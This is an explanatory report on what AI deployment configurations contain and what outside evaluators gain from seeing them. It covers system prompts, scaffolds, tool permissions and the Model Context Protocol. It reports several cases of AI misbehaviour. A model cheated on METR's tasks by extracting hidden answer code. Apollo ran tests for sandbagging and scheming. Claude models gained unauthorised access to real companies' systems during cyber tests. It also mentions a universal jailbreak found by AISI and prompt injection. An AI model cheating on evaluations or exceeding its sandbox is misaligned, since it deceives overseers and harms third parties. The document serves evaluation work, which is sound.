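# Disclosing AI deployment configurations to outside evaluators: what they gain and what can leak

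## What a deployment configuration contains and who asks to see it

A deployed AI system consists of a trained model and a deployment configuration, which is everything a company sets up around the model to put it to use. The configuration includes written instructions, tools, permissions, connections to data, run-time settings and the software that connects them. Outside evaluators (people or organisations other than the developer that test a model or system) want to see the configuration because it changes what the model does. Without it, they cannot tell whether a test result comes from the model or the configuration. But details the developer discloses can leak to attackers, who would use them to get around protections, or to competitors, who would copy them.

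### The model and the system

Strictly speaking, a model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, plus an architecture that fixes how to combine them. Given some text, it computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It needs other software to open a file, look up a price or retrieve yesterday's conversation.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, uses "system" to mean a model built into an application, with a user interface, data pipelines, safety filters and a setting in which people use it. One model can be used in many systems with different risks. The same model might answer homework questions in a chat window and, with a different configuration, run commands on a company's servers.

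### One request through a coding assistant

A programmer who types "The date test fails on Windows. Fix it." into a coding assistant has written only a small part of what the model will read.

The programmer's message goes first to the scaffold (many sources call it a harness), the software that builds the model's prompts, runs its tool calls, keeps its memory and decides when to retry or stop. The scaffold places a system prompt before the message, containing instructions from the developer or from the operator (a company that has built its product on the developer's model). The user usually never sees this prompt. In a coding assistant, the instructions might be to stay inside the project folder, run the tests before claiming success and refuse to write malware.

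Next the scaffold attaches descriptions of tools, such as those for reading a file, editing a file or running a command. Each description gives the tool's name, a sentence or two on what it does, and the arguments it takes. If some tools and data are in other systems, such as the company's bug tracker, the assistant can reach them through a context protocol, a standard way for an application to supply a model with both. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

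The model then processes everything the scaffold has assembled and produces a reply one token at a time, drawing each token from the probabilities it has just computed. Inference-time settings affect how it does this. Temperature controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one, reasoning effort controls how much intermediate working it writes before it answers, and a token budget caps the total number of tokens.

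The first reply is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and an argument, in effect a request to read the file that holds the date test. The model can only write the request, so the scaffold has to parse it, check it against the permissions (say this assistant may read and edit project files but needs approval before it installs anything), open the file and add the contents to the end of the record. The scaffold sends the full record back to the model, which writes another request. A small bug might take ten such rounds, while a long job can take hundreds and eventually make the record too long for the model to read at once. A scaffold may then apply compaction, which shortens the record while keeping what is still needed for the task.

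The loop stops when the model writes an ordinary reply instead of a tool request. An output filter may check that reply for forbidden material before the programmer sees it, and a similar filter may have checked the programmer's message before the model received it. These filters are part of the safeguards, along with refusal training, monitors and account controls.

The weights stayed the same throughout. Without the tools, the same model could only have guessed at what the test file contained and offered some advice. The tools, permissions and scaffold together determine the model's affordances, meaning what it can do in its setting. If the assistant had refused the request, an outsider who saw only the refusal could not have told whether it came from the model's training, the system prompt, or a filter on the input or output.

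Sources group these parts differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list the system prompt, affordances, context protocols, inference-time settings and scaffold architecture under "deployment configurations", and put filters and monitors under safety mitigations. Hurel and colleagues count system prompts as configuration but put tools and input and output filters under "environment and scaffolding". OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that a description of the tested system cover the model, reasoning setting, tool access, harness and safeguards together. A developer who promised to share "the deployment configuration" in Charnock's sense would not have promised to disclose anything about the filters, so an evaluator trying to explain a refusal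 would still lack information about one possible cause.

### Who does the testing

In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, put the number of outside evaluators at a few dozen organisations worldwide. Two of the best known are government bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Among private organisations, METR measures how substantial a task an AI system can carry out by itself. Apollo Research looks for scheming, where a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity and SecureBio on biology. Academics also do some of this work.

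Most outside evaluators work with what the developer chooses to share. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that by default it gives assessors information about, and access to, models it intends to make public, and that it provides more, such as non-public information, when an evaluation calls for it. Time is also short. NPR reported that SecureBio agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release and got four. An evaluator with weeks might work out parts of a hidden configuration by trial and error, but with only four days that is a poor use of time, particularly when the developer could supply the same facts in a short document.

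In a newer arrangement, embedded evaluators work inside the developer's company, with access to its internal systems and staff. Anthropic announced the first such partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture, in September 2026, and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for the arrangement partly on the grounds that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself.

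ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that these assessors may receive source code, monitoring systems and technical documentation "based on what each evaluation needs". Source code and documentation would probably include any scaffold or system prompt, so an embedded evaluator could in principle read a configuration directly. But the four projects, as ITPro describes them, concern training runs, alignment and monitoring, and none is mainly about the configuration of a public product. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access has "very narrow scopes". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

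### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

Evaluators may test what a system can do, what it tends to do, or how well the protections around it hold. Each test calls for a different configuration, which is one reason a score reported without its configuration is easy to misread.

A capability test measures whether the model could, for example, carry out a cyberattack or help someone make a pathogen. Refusals hide what the model knows, so evaluators ask for safeguards to be turned off. They may also ask for a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* uses OpenAI's word "railfree" for a version with neither system-level guardrails nor learned refusals. It also notes the scaffold alongside its scores, reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol got about 54% on a virology test without Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold.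 AISI also ran cyber tests on OpenAI models with the cyber filters switched off to measure underlying capability. OpenAI has said that the set-up in those tests did not reflect ordinary deployment, which is true and is intended in a capability test.

Behaviour tests, often called propensity tests, look for deception, sabotage and similar behaviour. Apollo assessed GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, in-context scheming and sabotage, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. In an earlier test, which OpenAI recounts, Apollo led GPT-5.5 to understand that high scores might get its deployment blocked or trigger "unlearning", the removal of what it knew. A scheming model would have had a reason to fail on purpose, but GPT-5.5 answered correctly. However, in 52% of those samples its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with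 none in the comparison condition. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence of how it behaves in deployment. A set-up closer to the real configuration might arouse less suspicion, though OpenAI's playbook leaves open how the choice of scaffold affects tests of this kind.

Evaluators testing safeguards need the protections switched on, preferably in the form that users will encounter. AISI's testers attacked the safeguards of GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that drew out forbidden cyber content across the malicious queries OpenAI supplied. They built a custom scaffold to reuse the pattern from turn to turn. If they had tested different filters from the ones that shipped, the finding would have been weak evidence about the product.

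In practice the categories overlap, because a capability score can depend on how the model behaves during the test. METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. The model cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had run on the same scaffold, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was around 11.3 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a very large margin of error. METR considers none of these measurements robust. It adds that the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

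### Access to the model and information about the configuration

Discussions of outside testing usually classify access by how much of the model's internals an evaluator can see. With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gave to each token or some of its activations. White-box access gives the evaluator the whole model, including weights, activations and gradients, and lets them train it further.

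None of this determines whether the evaluator knows the configuration. A company that sells an assistant built on an open-weight model can keep its system prompt private, even though anyone can download the model's weights. A developer could also show an evaluator the full prompt and every tool description while keeping the weights on its own servers.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) made an early argument for giving auditors more than query access. They use "outside-the-box" access to mean information about how a developer built and deployed a system, including source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and internal test results. According to their table of audit techniques, white-box access allows fine-tuning and every kind of attack they list, but auditors need outside-the-box access to review the developer's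 methods or data or to use its source code. Outside-the-box access alone doesn't let auditors query the model.

They object that audits of leading proprietary systems have relied on black-box access plus, at best, a little documentation. There are too many possible inputs to cover, so results depend heavily on which questions the auditor thinks to ask. A developer who knows the questions can adjust the answers without fixing the underlying flaw. The limit most relevant to configurations is that auditors cannot learn from queries what components a system has, so they cannot examine an input or output filter separately from the model. The refusing coding assistant is an example. They argue that contextual information helps auditors design better tests, notice likely problems and trace them to their source.

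Two years later, Charnock and colleagues took the separation further by distinguishing model access, model information and the time allowed, then combined the three in a scale from AL1 to AL3. Recent practice roughly follows this separation. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model, a railfree version and the model's raw reasoning, and separately received a guide for outside assessors on setting up the Codex scaffold. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also separates the access that participating developers gave to their most capable internal models from the non-public information they provided about how they used and monitored AI internally.

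Not everyone accepted the case against black-box audits. mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), by an auditor who does such work commercially, dismissed the paper as academics writing about something that mostly happens outside academia. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is milder, treating black-box access as the minimum for an audit and leaving open when more is needed. It also credits black-box audits with producing results that are faithful to how the system would behave in practice.

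That advantage depends on what the auditor is querying. Someone who audits a hiring tool already in use sends applications to the same system that real applicants face, so the audit tests the deployed configuration even if the auditor can't read it. An evaluator of a frontier model before release is often querying a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) through a programming interface, inside the evaluator's own scaffold and with some safeguards off. The results apply to that setup, and whether they carry over to the product depends on how far the two configurations differ. Testing the released product removes the mismatch, but as Charnock and colleagues point out, the product's guardrails can hide how capable the underlying model is.

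## System prompts: what they change and what an evaluator learns from reading them

The scaffold joins the system prompt, tool descriptions and user's message into one sequence of tokens, adding marker tokens to show where each part starts and whether it came from the system, the user or a tool. The system prompt normally goes first. The model computes each token of its reply from everything before it, so a line near the top can still affect the end of a long answer.

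The system prompt has authority over later text because developers train the model to follow it, not because it comes first. A company that limits its assistant to cooking needs that limit to hold when a user asks for tax advice. Developers therefore train the model on examples of conflicting instructions and reward replies that follow the higher-ranking one. The system prompt usually ranks above the user, and both rank above text that arrives through a tool, such as a web page. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, trace the idea to a 2024 paper by Eric Wallace and colleagues, *The Instruction Hierarchy*. Training makes models tend to follow this ranking but doesn't guarantee that they will. Gupta and Tanwisuth note that models frequently break the hierarchy on IHEval, a benchmark of conflicting instructions. For the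 same reason, a prompt that tells the model to keep its contents secret may not stop users from extracting them.

### What production prompts contain

Most companies keep their system prompts private, so researchers who want to study many of them have to work from leaks. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) merged four public collections into a set of 407 prompts from 62 companies. Only 31 came from an official source, and the rest are leaked or reconstructed copies that the researchers could not verify. Prompts for chat assistants averaged 5,630 words and prompts for coding agents 3,878.

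A production prompt typically contains a role for the model, rules on what to refuse, instructions for using tools and a prescribed style. Patsakis and colleagues sorted prompt text with a simple keyword classifier, which assigned about 58% of the words to tools and protocols, 12% to formatting and style, 5% to safety policy and 3% to identity or persona. They also counted 4,725 lines with emphatic wording such as NEVER or CRITICAL, of which 639 concerned tool protocols and only 56 concerned harmful content. In a small check, the classifier labeled 35 of 48 blocks correctly, so the percentages are rough, but errors of that size probably don't explain the gap between 58% for tools and 5% for safety.

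Even one sentence of safety text, such as an instruction to decline questions about pathogens, could decide the result of an entire biology test. Prompts may also contain conflicting instructions. Patsakis and colleagues found requests for both brevity and thoroughness in 286 of the 407 files. They caution that this doesn't prove a contradiction, since the two requests may apply to different situations. An evaluator with the prompt could check whether they do.

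### Inability or an instruction to refuse

Charnock and colleagues include the system prompt in even the lowest of their three levels of disclosure. The main benefit they give is that an evaluator may be able to tell whether a system failed to answer a dangerous question because the model lacks the knowledge or because the prompt told it to refuse.

In an illustrative example with invented numbers, an evaluator puts 100 hazardous questions to a deployed system, then to the same model without its system prompt, then to a helpful-only version, also without the prompt. None of the tests use input or output filters.

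| Version tested | Questions answered | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed system | 10 | |
| Same model, no system prompt | 60 | 50 |
| Helpful-only version, no system prompt | 85 | 25 |

If each set of answered questions contains the previous one, 50 of the deployed system's 90 failures came from the prompt, 25 from refusal training and 15 from inability. "Inability" here means only that the helpful-only version failed under this evaluator's methods. Better elicitation might get answers to some of those 15 questions.

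The questions the deployed system answers correctly may not all be among those the model answers correctly without the prompt. A prompt that explains how to use a search tool, for example, could help the model answer questions it would otherwise get wrong. If five of the deployed system's ten correct answers depended on such help, the version without the prompt would lose those five and have to gain 55 others to reach 60. The prompt would then have blocked 55 questions, though the totals differ by 50. An evaluator could see this by recording each answer rather than only the totals.

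The system prompt and refusal training may also block some of the same questions. Suppose the evaluator runs a fourth test, on the helpful-only version with the system prompt restored, and that version answers 30 questions. The prompt alone therefore blocks 55 of the 85 questions that the helpful-only version can answer, while refusal training alone blocks 25. These add up to 80, but the deployed system failed on only 75 of the 85, so both protections must block five of the same questions (assuming the two work independently). Removing only one protection would leave those five blocked by the other.

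An evaluator who has only the deployed product sees 10 answers and 90 failures, and cannot tell whether inability explains all, some or none of the failures. If the developer also provides the helpful-only version, the evaluator can attribute 15 failures to inability, but cannot tell how many of the other 75 come from the system prompt and how many from training. In a real product, filters might also cause some of these.

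That division matters because a prompt is much easier to replace than training. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the prompt on the Claude apps does not apply to the company's programming interface. Operators who build on that interface write their own prompts. In the example, an operator who left out the refusal instructions could get answers to 60 of the hazardous questions. An evaluator who attributed all 75 refusals to training would expect the operator to get only 10 answers.

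Charnock's argument needs a qualification, because the evaluator gets the figure of 50 by running the model without its prompt, which doesn't require reading the prompt. Reading it would explain the 50. The cause could be a rule against hazardous biology, or a rule that the assistant only discusses cooking, which would block harmless biology questions too. An evaluator who can read the prompt but not remove it has a likely explanation for the refusals but can't measure how many questions the model would otherwise have answered. The strongest arrangement therefore lets the evaluator both read the prompt and run the model without it.

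### Experiments that change only the wording

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested how much a system prompt alone can change a model's response to the same request. They wrote prompts with eight different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. They expressed each priority at three levels of clarity, from a vague instruction to an explicit rule with a default for uncertain cases, and wrote three versions of each combination. They then tested the prompts on 13 models, using safe and unsafe requests from existing benchmarks.

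A rise in refusals could mean that the model has become better at recognising dangerous requests, or that it has become more willing to refuse anything. Gupta and Tanwisuth separated the two with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and FA the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z turns each share into a position on a standard normal curve. Then:

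d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

A higher d′ means that refusals separate unsafe from safe requests more accurately. A lower c means that the model refuses more readily.

Prompts mostly changed c, which averaged 0.553 when they told the model to prioritise answering and 0.302 when they told it to prioritise refusing. The shift was in the same direction for all 13 models. If d′ stays at 2.4, close to the average in the experiment, this change in c raises refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82% and refusals of safe requests from about 4% to 7%.

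Clearer instructions had a similar effect. The value of c fell from 0.506 with vague instructions to 0.435 with explicit ones and 0.363 with explicit ones that included a default, while d′ barely changed. d′ depended far more on the model than on the prompt. On this evidence, a developer who relies on a prompt to make a poorly discriminating model safe will mostly get a model that refuses more.

Prompts also changed how often models asked for clarification, which they did in 47.4% of responses under prompts that encouraged it and 32.3% under the other prompts. Gupta and Tanwisuth point out that standard evaluations often score a clarifying question as a refusal. In the example of 100 hazardous questions, some of the 50 failures attributed to the prompt might therefore be requests for details that a persistent user could supply.

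These results are much more reliable for the ten open-weight models, which faced 850 safety requests, than for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which faced only 28 to 30 each. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, did the first round of classification. In a check of 105 responses from the frontier models, a human rater agreed with the final labels on 72. Each test prompt also stressed one priority, while a production prompt combines dozens of instructions with tool outputs and earlier conversation. Gupta and Tanwisuth leave open whether the pattern holds in production.

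Any experiment of this kind also has to separate the effect of an instruction's meaning from the effect of editing the prompt. Deleting a sentence shortens the prompt and may change how the model interprets the surrounding sentences. Researchers can control for this by replacing the sentence with a neutral one of about the same length. If the replacement changes behaviour as much as the deletion does, the instruction's content probably wasn't responsible.

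The evaluator's own prompts can also distort results. Many safety tests use a second model to judge whether responses are harmful, based on criteria in a written prompt. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), one judge model scored six tested models under 12 different judge prompts. It marked between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses as harmful, depending on the prompt. Rewording the judge prompt without changing its structure or framing shifted results by up to 20.1 percentage points. An evaluator who compares a system with and without its system prompt therefore has to keep the judge prompt's wording fixed and publish it, or readers may mistake a change in the scoring for a change in the model.

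### Checking behaviour against stated rules

Charnock and colleagues also claim that disclosure lets evaluators check more accurately whether a model follows its stated guidelines. They cite *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which audited models against developers' published behavioural rules.

The audit covered 16 models from six developers. Ahmed and colleagues extracted 118 statements from three documents: OpenAI's model specification, Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and the rules for Sparrow, an earlier chatbot from Google's DeepMind. For each statement, they used GPT-4.1 to generate situations that would test it and turn them into prompts. OpenAI's rule that the assistant should be "rationally optimistic", for instance, led to a message from a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement. The researchers kept 20 prompts per statement, or 2,360 in total,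 and used judge models to assess whether each response complied.

The main measure, three-way consistency, uses a developer's own model to judge its responses against the developer's own rules. It is meant as a minimum standard, since the developer has little basis to object that a rival supplied the judge or the rules. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64.

The scores don't measure how often users encounter violations, because Ahmed and colleagues chose test prompts with a spread of ratings to draw out both compliant and non-compliant responses. Google's result is also weak evidence of a broken promise, because the Sparrow rules date from 2022 and the audit applied them to later Gemini models. The judges also made mistakes. Under OpenAI's rule on preventing imminent harm, the assistant should offer generic safety advice and admit its lack of expertise. Judges marked models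 as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR in an emergency, although the situation required CPR. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low scores to the rule's wording and the judges' narrow reading of it.

SpecEval tested published specifications, not product system prompts, so it supports Charnock's point indirectly. The same method would work on a system prompt if an evaluator could read it. The evaluator could turn each rule into a set of test questions and measure how often the deployed system follows it. They could also compare the prompt with the published specification. If a company promises that its model will present several sides of political questions, but its product's system prompt instructs the model to favour one, the product will violate the specification by following the prompt. An evaluator who saw only the responses could find the failure but would have to guess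 at the reason.

### Grok in May and July 2025

Two incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, show how a prompt change can affect a product already in public use. The company's chatbot, Grok, replies to posts on the social network X.

In May 2025 Grok began bringing up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. According to xAI's explanation, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said that this violated its internal policies and core values. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that an xAI co-founder had also blamed an employee's unapproved prompt change in February, when Grok briefly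 censored sources saying that Elon Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change. Cheddar's *Grok chatbot focus on South African politics was unauthorized* reports that it also promised to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review, and to set up a round-the-clock team to handle incidents.

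In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI traced the problem to an update on July 7 at about 11 p.m. Pacific time. The update had brought deprecated instructions back into use, according to an xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). These instructions changed how the bot interpreted users' posts. For the 16 hours the update was live, the bot was susceptible to existing posts on X, including extremist ones, according to the apology in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). xAI removed the old code, rebuilt the surrounding system and said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

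That explanation comes from the company responsible, and it probably understates the model's role, since the model produced the posts even if the old instructions may have triggered them. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall of George Washington University said he wasn't surprised, given that developers initially train such models on unfiltered online data. He added that models don't "precisely understand their system prompts". Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment found large differences between models, which suggests that a different model might have handled the same instructions better. An evaluator would need to run Grok with and without the old instructions, and ideally another model with them, to tell how much the instructions and the model each contributed.

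Still, in both incidents xAI attributed a change in a live product's behaviour to its instructions and not to retraining. An evaluator who tested Grok on July 6 would have tested a different configuration from the one users had two days later.

### What xAI and Anthropic publish

xAI did put prompts online after the May incident, and xAI's GitHub page lists a public collection for the Grok assistant and the bot on X. The July incident exposed a gap in it. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison noticed that xAI's account of the failure quoted a line telling Grok not to be afraid of offending the politically correct. He couldn't find that line anywhere in the history of the published prompts. xAI updated the collection by hand, and Willison urged it to make the collection update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. Without such a link, outsiders have no assurance that the text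 on GitHub is the text in use.

xAI has continued to address problems with its models by editing prompts. Grok 4 sometimes responded to "What do you think?" by searching for the opinions of Musk or xAI to align itself with them. xAI said it had changed the prompts to mitigate this and shared the details on GitHub (Willison, 2025). An evaluator can use a published change like this to design a before-and-after test and to check whether the fix works on questions the developer didn't anticipate.

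Anthropic began publishing the system prompts for its Claude apps in August 2024, as reported in Benzinga's *Google, Amazon-Backed OpenAI Rival Anthropic Releases System Prompts That Run Claude*. The releases are dated, so outsiders can see how the wording changes from one model to the next. But for current models Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt, the one it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It also doesn't publish the prompts that operators write for products built on Claude.

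Patsakis and colleagues estimated what published system prompts omit by comparing five of them with leaked prompts for the same models. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. Tools and protocols took up about 17% of the published text and 57% of the leaked text. Multiplying the averages suggests roughly 500 words of tool material in a published prompt and 11,500 in a leaked one, which would account for most of the difference in length. Safety policy made up about 35% of the published text and 9% of the leaked text, so someone who read only the published prompts would overestimate the share of the full prompt that deals with safety.

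The leaks are unverified, but those for four of the five models contained 76% to 94% of the five-word sequences in the official text, which suggests that they captured at least that text accurately. The fifth, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, contained only 38%. If the other four are broadly right, an evaluator who reads Anthropic's publications can learn much of what the company tells Claude about how to behave in conversation, but little of what it tells Claude about searching the web, running code or handling files.

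## Tools, permissions and context protocols

Published system prompts leave out most of the instructions about tools. A tool is a function, such as reading a file or sending an email, that ordinary software runs when the model outputs a request for it. With tools, a model can do harm directly, for example by deleting a file, as well as by giving bad advice. To judge how much harm a system could do, an evaluator therefore needs to know which tools it has and what limits their use.

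### A tool call, step by step

Suppose an AI agent works on the code repository of a company that makes payroll software. (A repository stores a project's files along with a history of changes.) An employee asks the agent which tax rate the software applies to overtime. To find out, the agent has to make at least one tool call, which goes as follows:

1. The scaffold gives the model the tool descriptions. Each includes a schema that lists the arguments the tool accepts, which for a file reader is the location of a file.
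2. The model writes a request containing the tool's name and the location of the tax file. Nothing has happened outside the model yet.
3. The scaffold checks the request against its permission rules. It may run the call immediately, ask the employee to approve it, or refuse.
4. If the call passes, ordinary software carries it out. When the file is on another company's server, the scaffold also sends a credential, such as an access token, and the server checks whether that credential covers the operation.
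5. The scaffold returns the result to the model. If the call failed, the result is an error message, which may help the model correct its request.

Failures at different steps can look the same to the user. If the agent replies that it couldn't find the tax rate, the model may have requested the wrong file, the scaffold may have blocked the call, or the credential may not have covered the right folder. Only the first is evidence that the model lacks ability.

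A log of every tool call and its result would show what happened. The log should come from the scaffold and not just from the text the model reads. A developers' guide by AI Engineer explains that application code can call tools without a request from the model and keep intermediate data out of the model's view.

### Stated, granted and enforced permissions

A developer who tells an evaluator that an agent "can't change files" could mean several things. The system prompt may include an instruction not to change them. This is a stated permission, and it works only if the model follows the instruction. The agent's credential may allow reading but not writing. This is a granted permission, and it works even if the model ignores its instructions, provided the server checks credentials properly. The network or a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running software) may also block the connection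 needed to make a change. This is an enforced permission, and it holds even if the agent's credential allows writing.

These permissions can disagree. The table shows what happens when the payroll agent tries to change a file under four configurations.

| System prompt | Credential | Connection to repository | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Read | Open | Server rejects the change |
| Read only | Read and write | Open | Change goes through |
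| May edit | Read | Open | Server rejects the change |
| May edit | Read and write | Blocked | Change never reaches the server |

An evaluator who had only the system prompt would consider the first two configurations equally safe, even though the model in the second could alter the company's code by disobeying a single instruction. An evaluator who tested the third without knowing about the credential might conclude that the model is bad at editing code, when in fact the server had rejected every edit.

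Tool labels are another kind of stated permission. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a tool's developer can mark it as read-only, and an application may then run it without asking the user. But in a March post, the protocol's maintainers warn that a tool labeled read-only could still delete files (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They recommend network controls or sandboxing for anything that needs a guarantee.

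They also report that about 17% of users turn on the read-only mode of GitHub's MCP server, which connects agents to code repositories. According to MCP Blog (2026), this mode hides every tool that lacks a read-only label. That limits what the model can request through the server but doesn't change the credential, so an agent with another tool that can use the same credential may still be able to write. The other 83% don't necessarily have agents with write access, since some may have issued read-only credentials. An evaluator would have to look at both the tool list and the credential to tell whether an agent can write.

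### One model with read or write access

An example with invented numbers shows how much the credential can matter. Suppose the payroll agent handles 10,000 requests a month and tries to make an unwanted change in 0.1% of them, either by mistake or because of prompt injection, where text in a file tricks the model into following someone else's instructions. The expected number of unwanted changes is:

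unwanted changes = requests × attempt rate × share of attempts that succeed

The model attempts ten unwanted changes a month. With a read-only credential, none succeed. With write access and a human reviewer who catches nine in ten bad changes, one succeeds, and without the reviewer all ten do. An evaluator who measured only how often the model attempts such changes would report 0.1% in all three cases.

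The calculation assumes that the attempt rate stays the same when the agent gains write access. The rate could rise, because a model may attempt more edits when it has an editing tool, so the evaluator should measure it under each configuration. The number of changes also doesn't measure how serious they are. A stray edit to a comment does no harm, while an edit to the tax table could make every customer pay its employees the wrong amount if the company releases updates automatically.

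Read-only access has risks too. An agent that can read private code and send emails could send the code to an outsider without changing any files. The protocol's maintainers likewise say that a tool for searching emails is neither safe nor dangerous on its own. Users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, so an evaluator who checks each tool separately could miss a risk that arises only from the combination.

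### How the Model Context Protocol works

Without a shared standard such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the payroll company might need to write separate connecting software for its repository, its bug tracker and its customer database. According to the release post for the current specification, dated July 28, 2026, the main software kits for building with MCP get close to half a billion downloads a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

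Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) distinguishes hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application that runs the model, here the payroll agent's software. For each server it connects to, the host creates a client that communicates only with that server. A server might give access to the repository or the bug tracker, and can run on the same machine as the host or elsewhere. The host keeps the full conversation, controls which connections are allowed and enforces consent rules. Servers are supposed to receive only the information they need and cannot access one another.

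Servers can offer tools and resources. Resources are data for the user or model to read, such as a file or a database record. The client asks the server for a list of its tools, and the host passes their descriptions to the model. When the model requests a tool, the client sends the call to the server and returns the result.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to check the inputs they receive and to control access. It also recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and that applications ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. Since these are recommendations, an application can follow the protocol and still run every call without asking anyone. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a product's use of the protocol whether a person approves its actions.

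Authorisation, in which a server decides what a client may do, is optional. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how it works for servers reached over the web. The client presents an access token with one or more scopes, each covering a type of operation, such as reading files or writing them. If the payroll agent tries to save a file with a token that only covers reading, the server should refuse and name the missing scope.

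The client can respond by requesting a new token with the old scopes plus the missing one, and the specification recommends that clients acting for a user try this. An agent that starts a task with read-only access might therefore finish it with write access if the employee approves the request. A list of the agent's initial scopes would not reveal this, so the evaluator would also need to know which additional scopes the agent can request and who approves them.

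This process doesn't apply to servers that run as local programs and exchange text directly with the host. They take credentials from the environment they run in, such as a setting on the employee's computer. An evaluator would have to find out which credentials are stored there and what each one allows.

### What is public and what is private

A developer that says only that its product uses MCP has disclosed very little, because the specification is public. Evaluators need to know how the developer has used the protocol.

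| Part | Public in the standard | Private to the deployment | What an evaluator could then test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and tools | How clients find and call tools | Which servers and tools the agent has | Whether a combination of tools lets private data out |
| Scopes | How servers check tokens | Which scopes the agent has or can request | Whether operations outside those scopes fail |
| Data sources | How servers offer resources | Which files and databases the agent can reach | Whether it can open records meant to be off limits |
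| Approval rules | Advice to let people deny calls | Which calls run without approval | Whether sensitive calls really wait for a person |

Network rules are also private, and for the most part the operator sets them outside MCP altogether.

An evaluator who doesn't know an agent's tools and permissions can still give it tasks and watch what it does. But if the agent never opens the customer database, the evaluator won't know whether a permission stopped it, the model chose not to, or the database wasn't connected. To test whether the agent can open salary records, the evaluator has to know that they exist and where they are.

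Asking the agent to list its tools is a poor substitute for disclosure, because the model may leave some out or invent others. Even an accurate list may apply only to the evaluator's account. MCP lets a server offer different tools depending on the authorisation a client presents, so an evaluator with a basic test account might see three tools while a paying customer's administrator sees thirty. The list can also change. A useful disclosure would therefore give the date and account type as well as the tools.

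### The misconfigured tests of 2026

In 2026, AI models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems. All six took place in, or while interacting with, a test environment run by Irregular, one of Anthropic's outside evaluators. The model's task was to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

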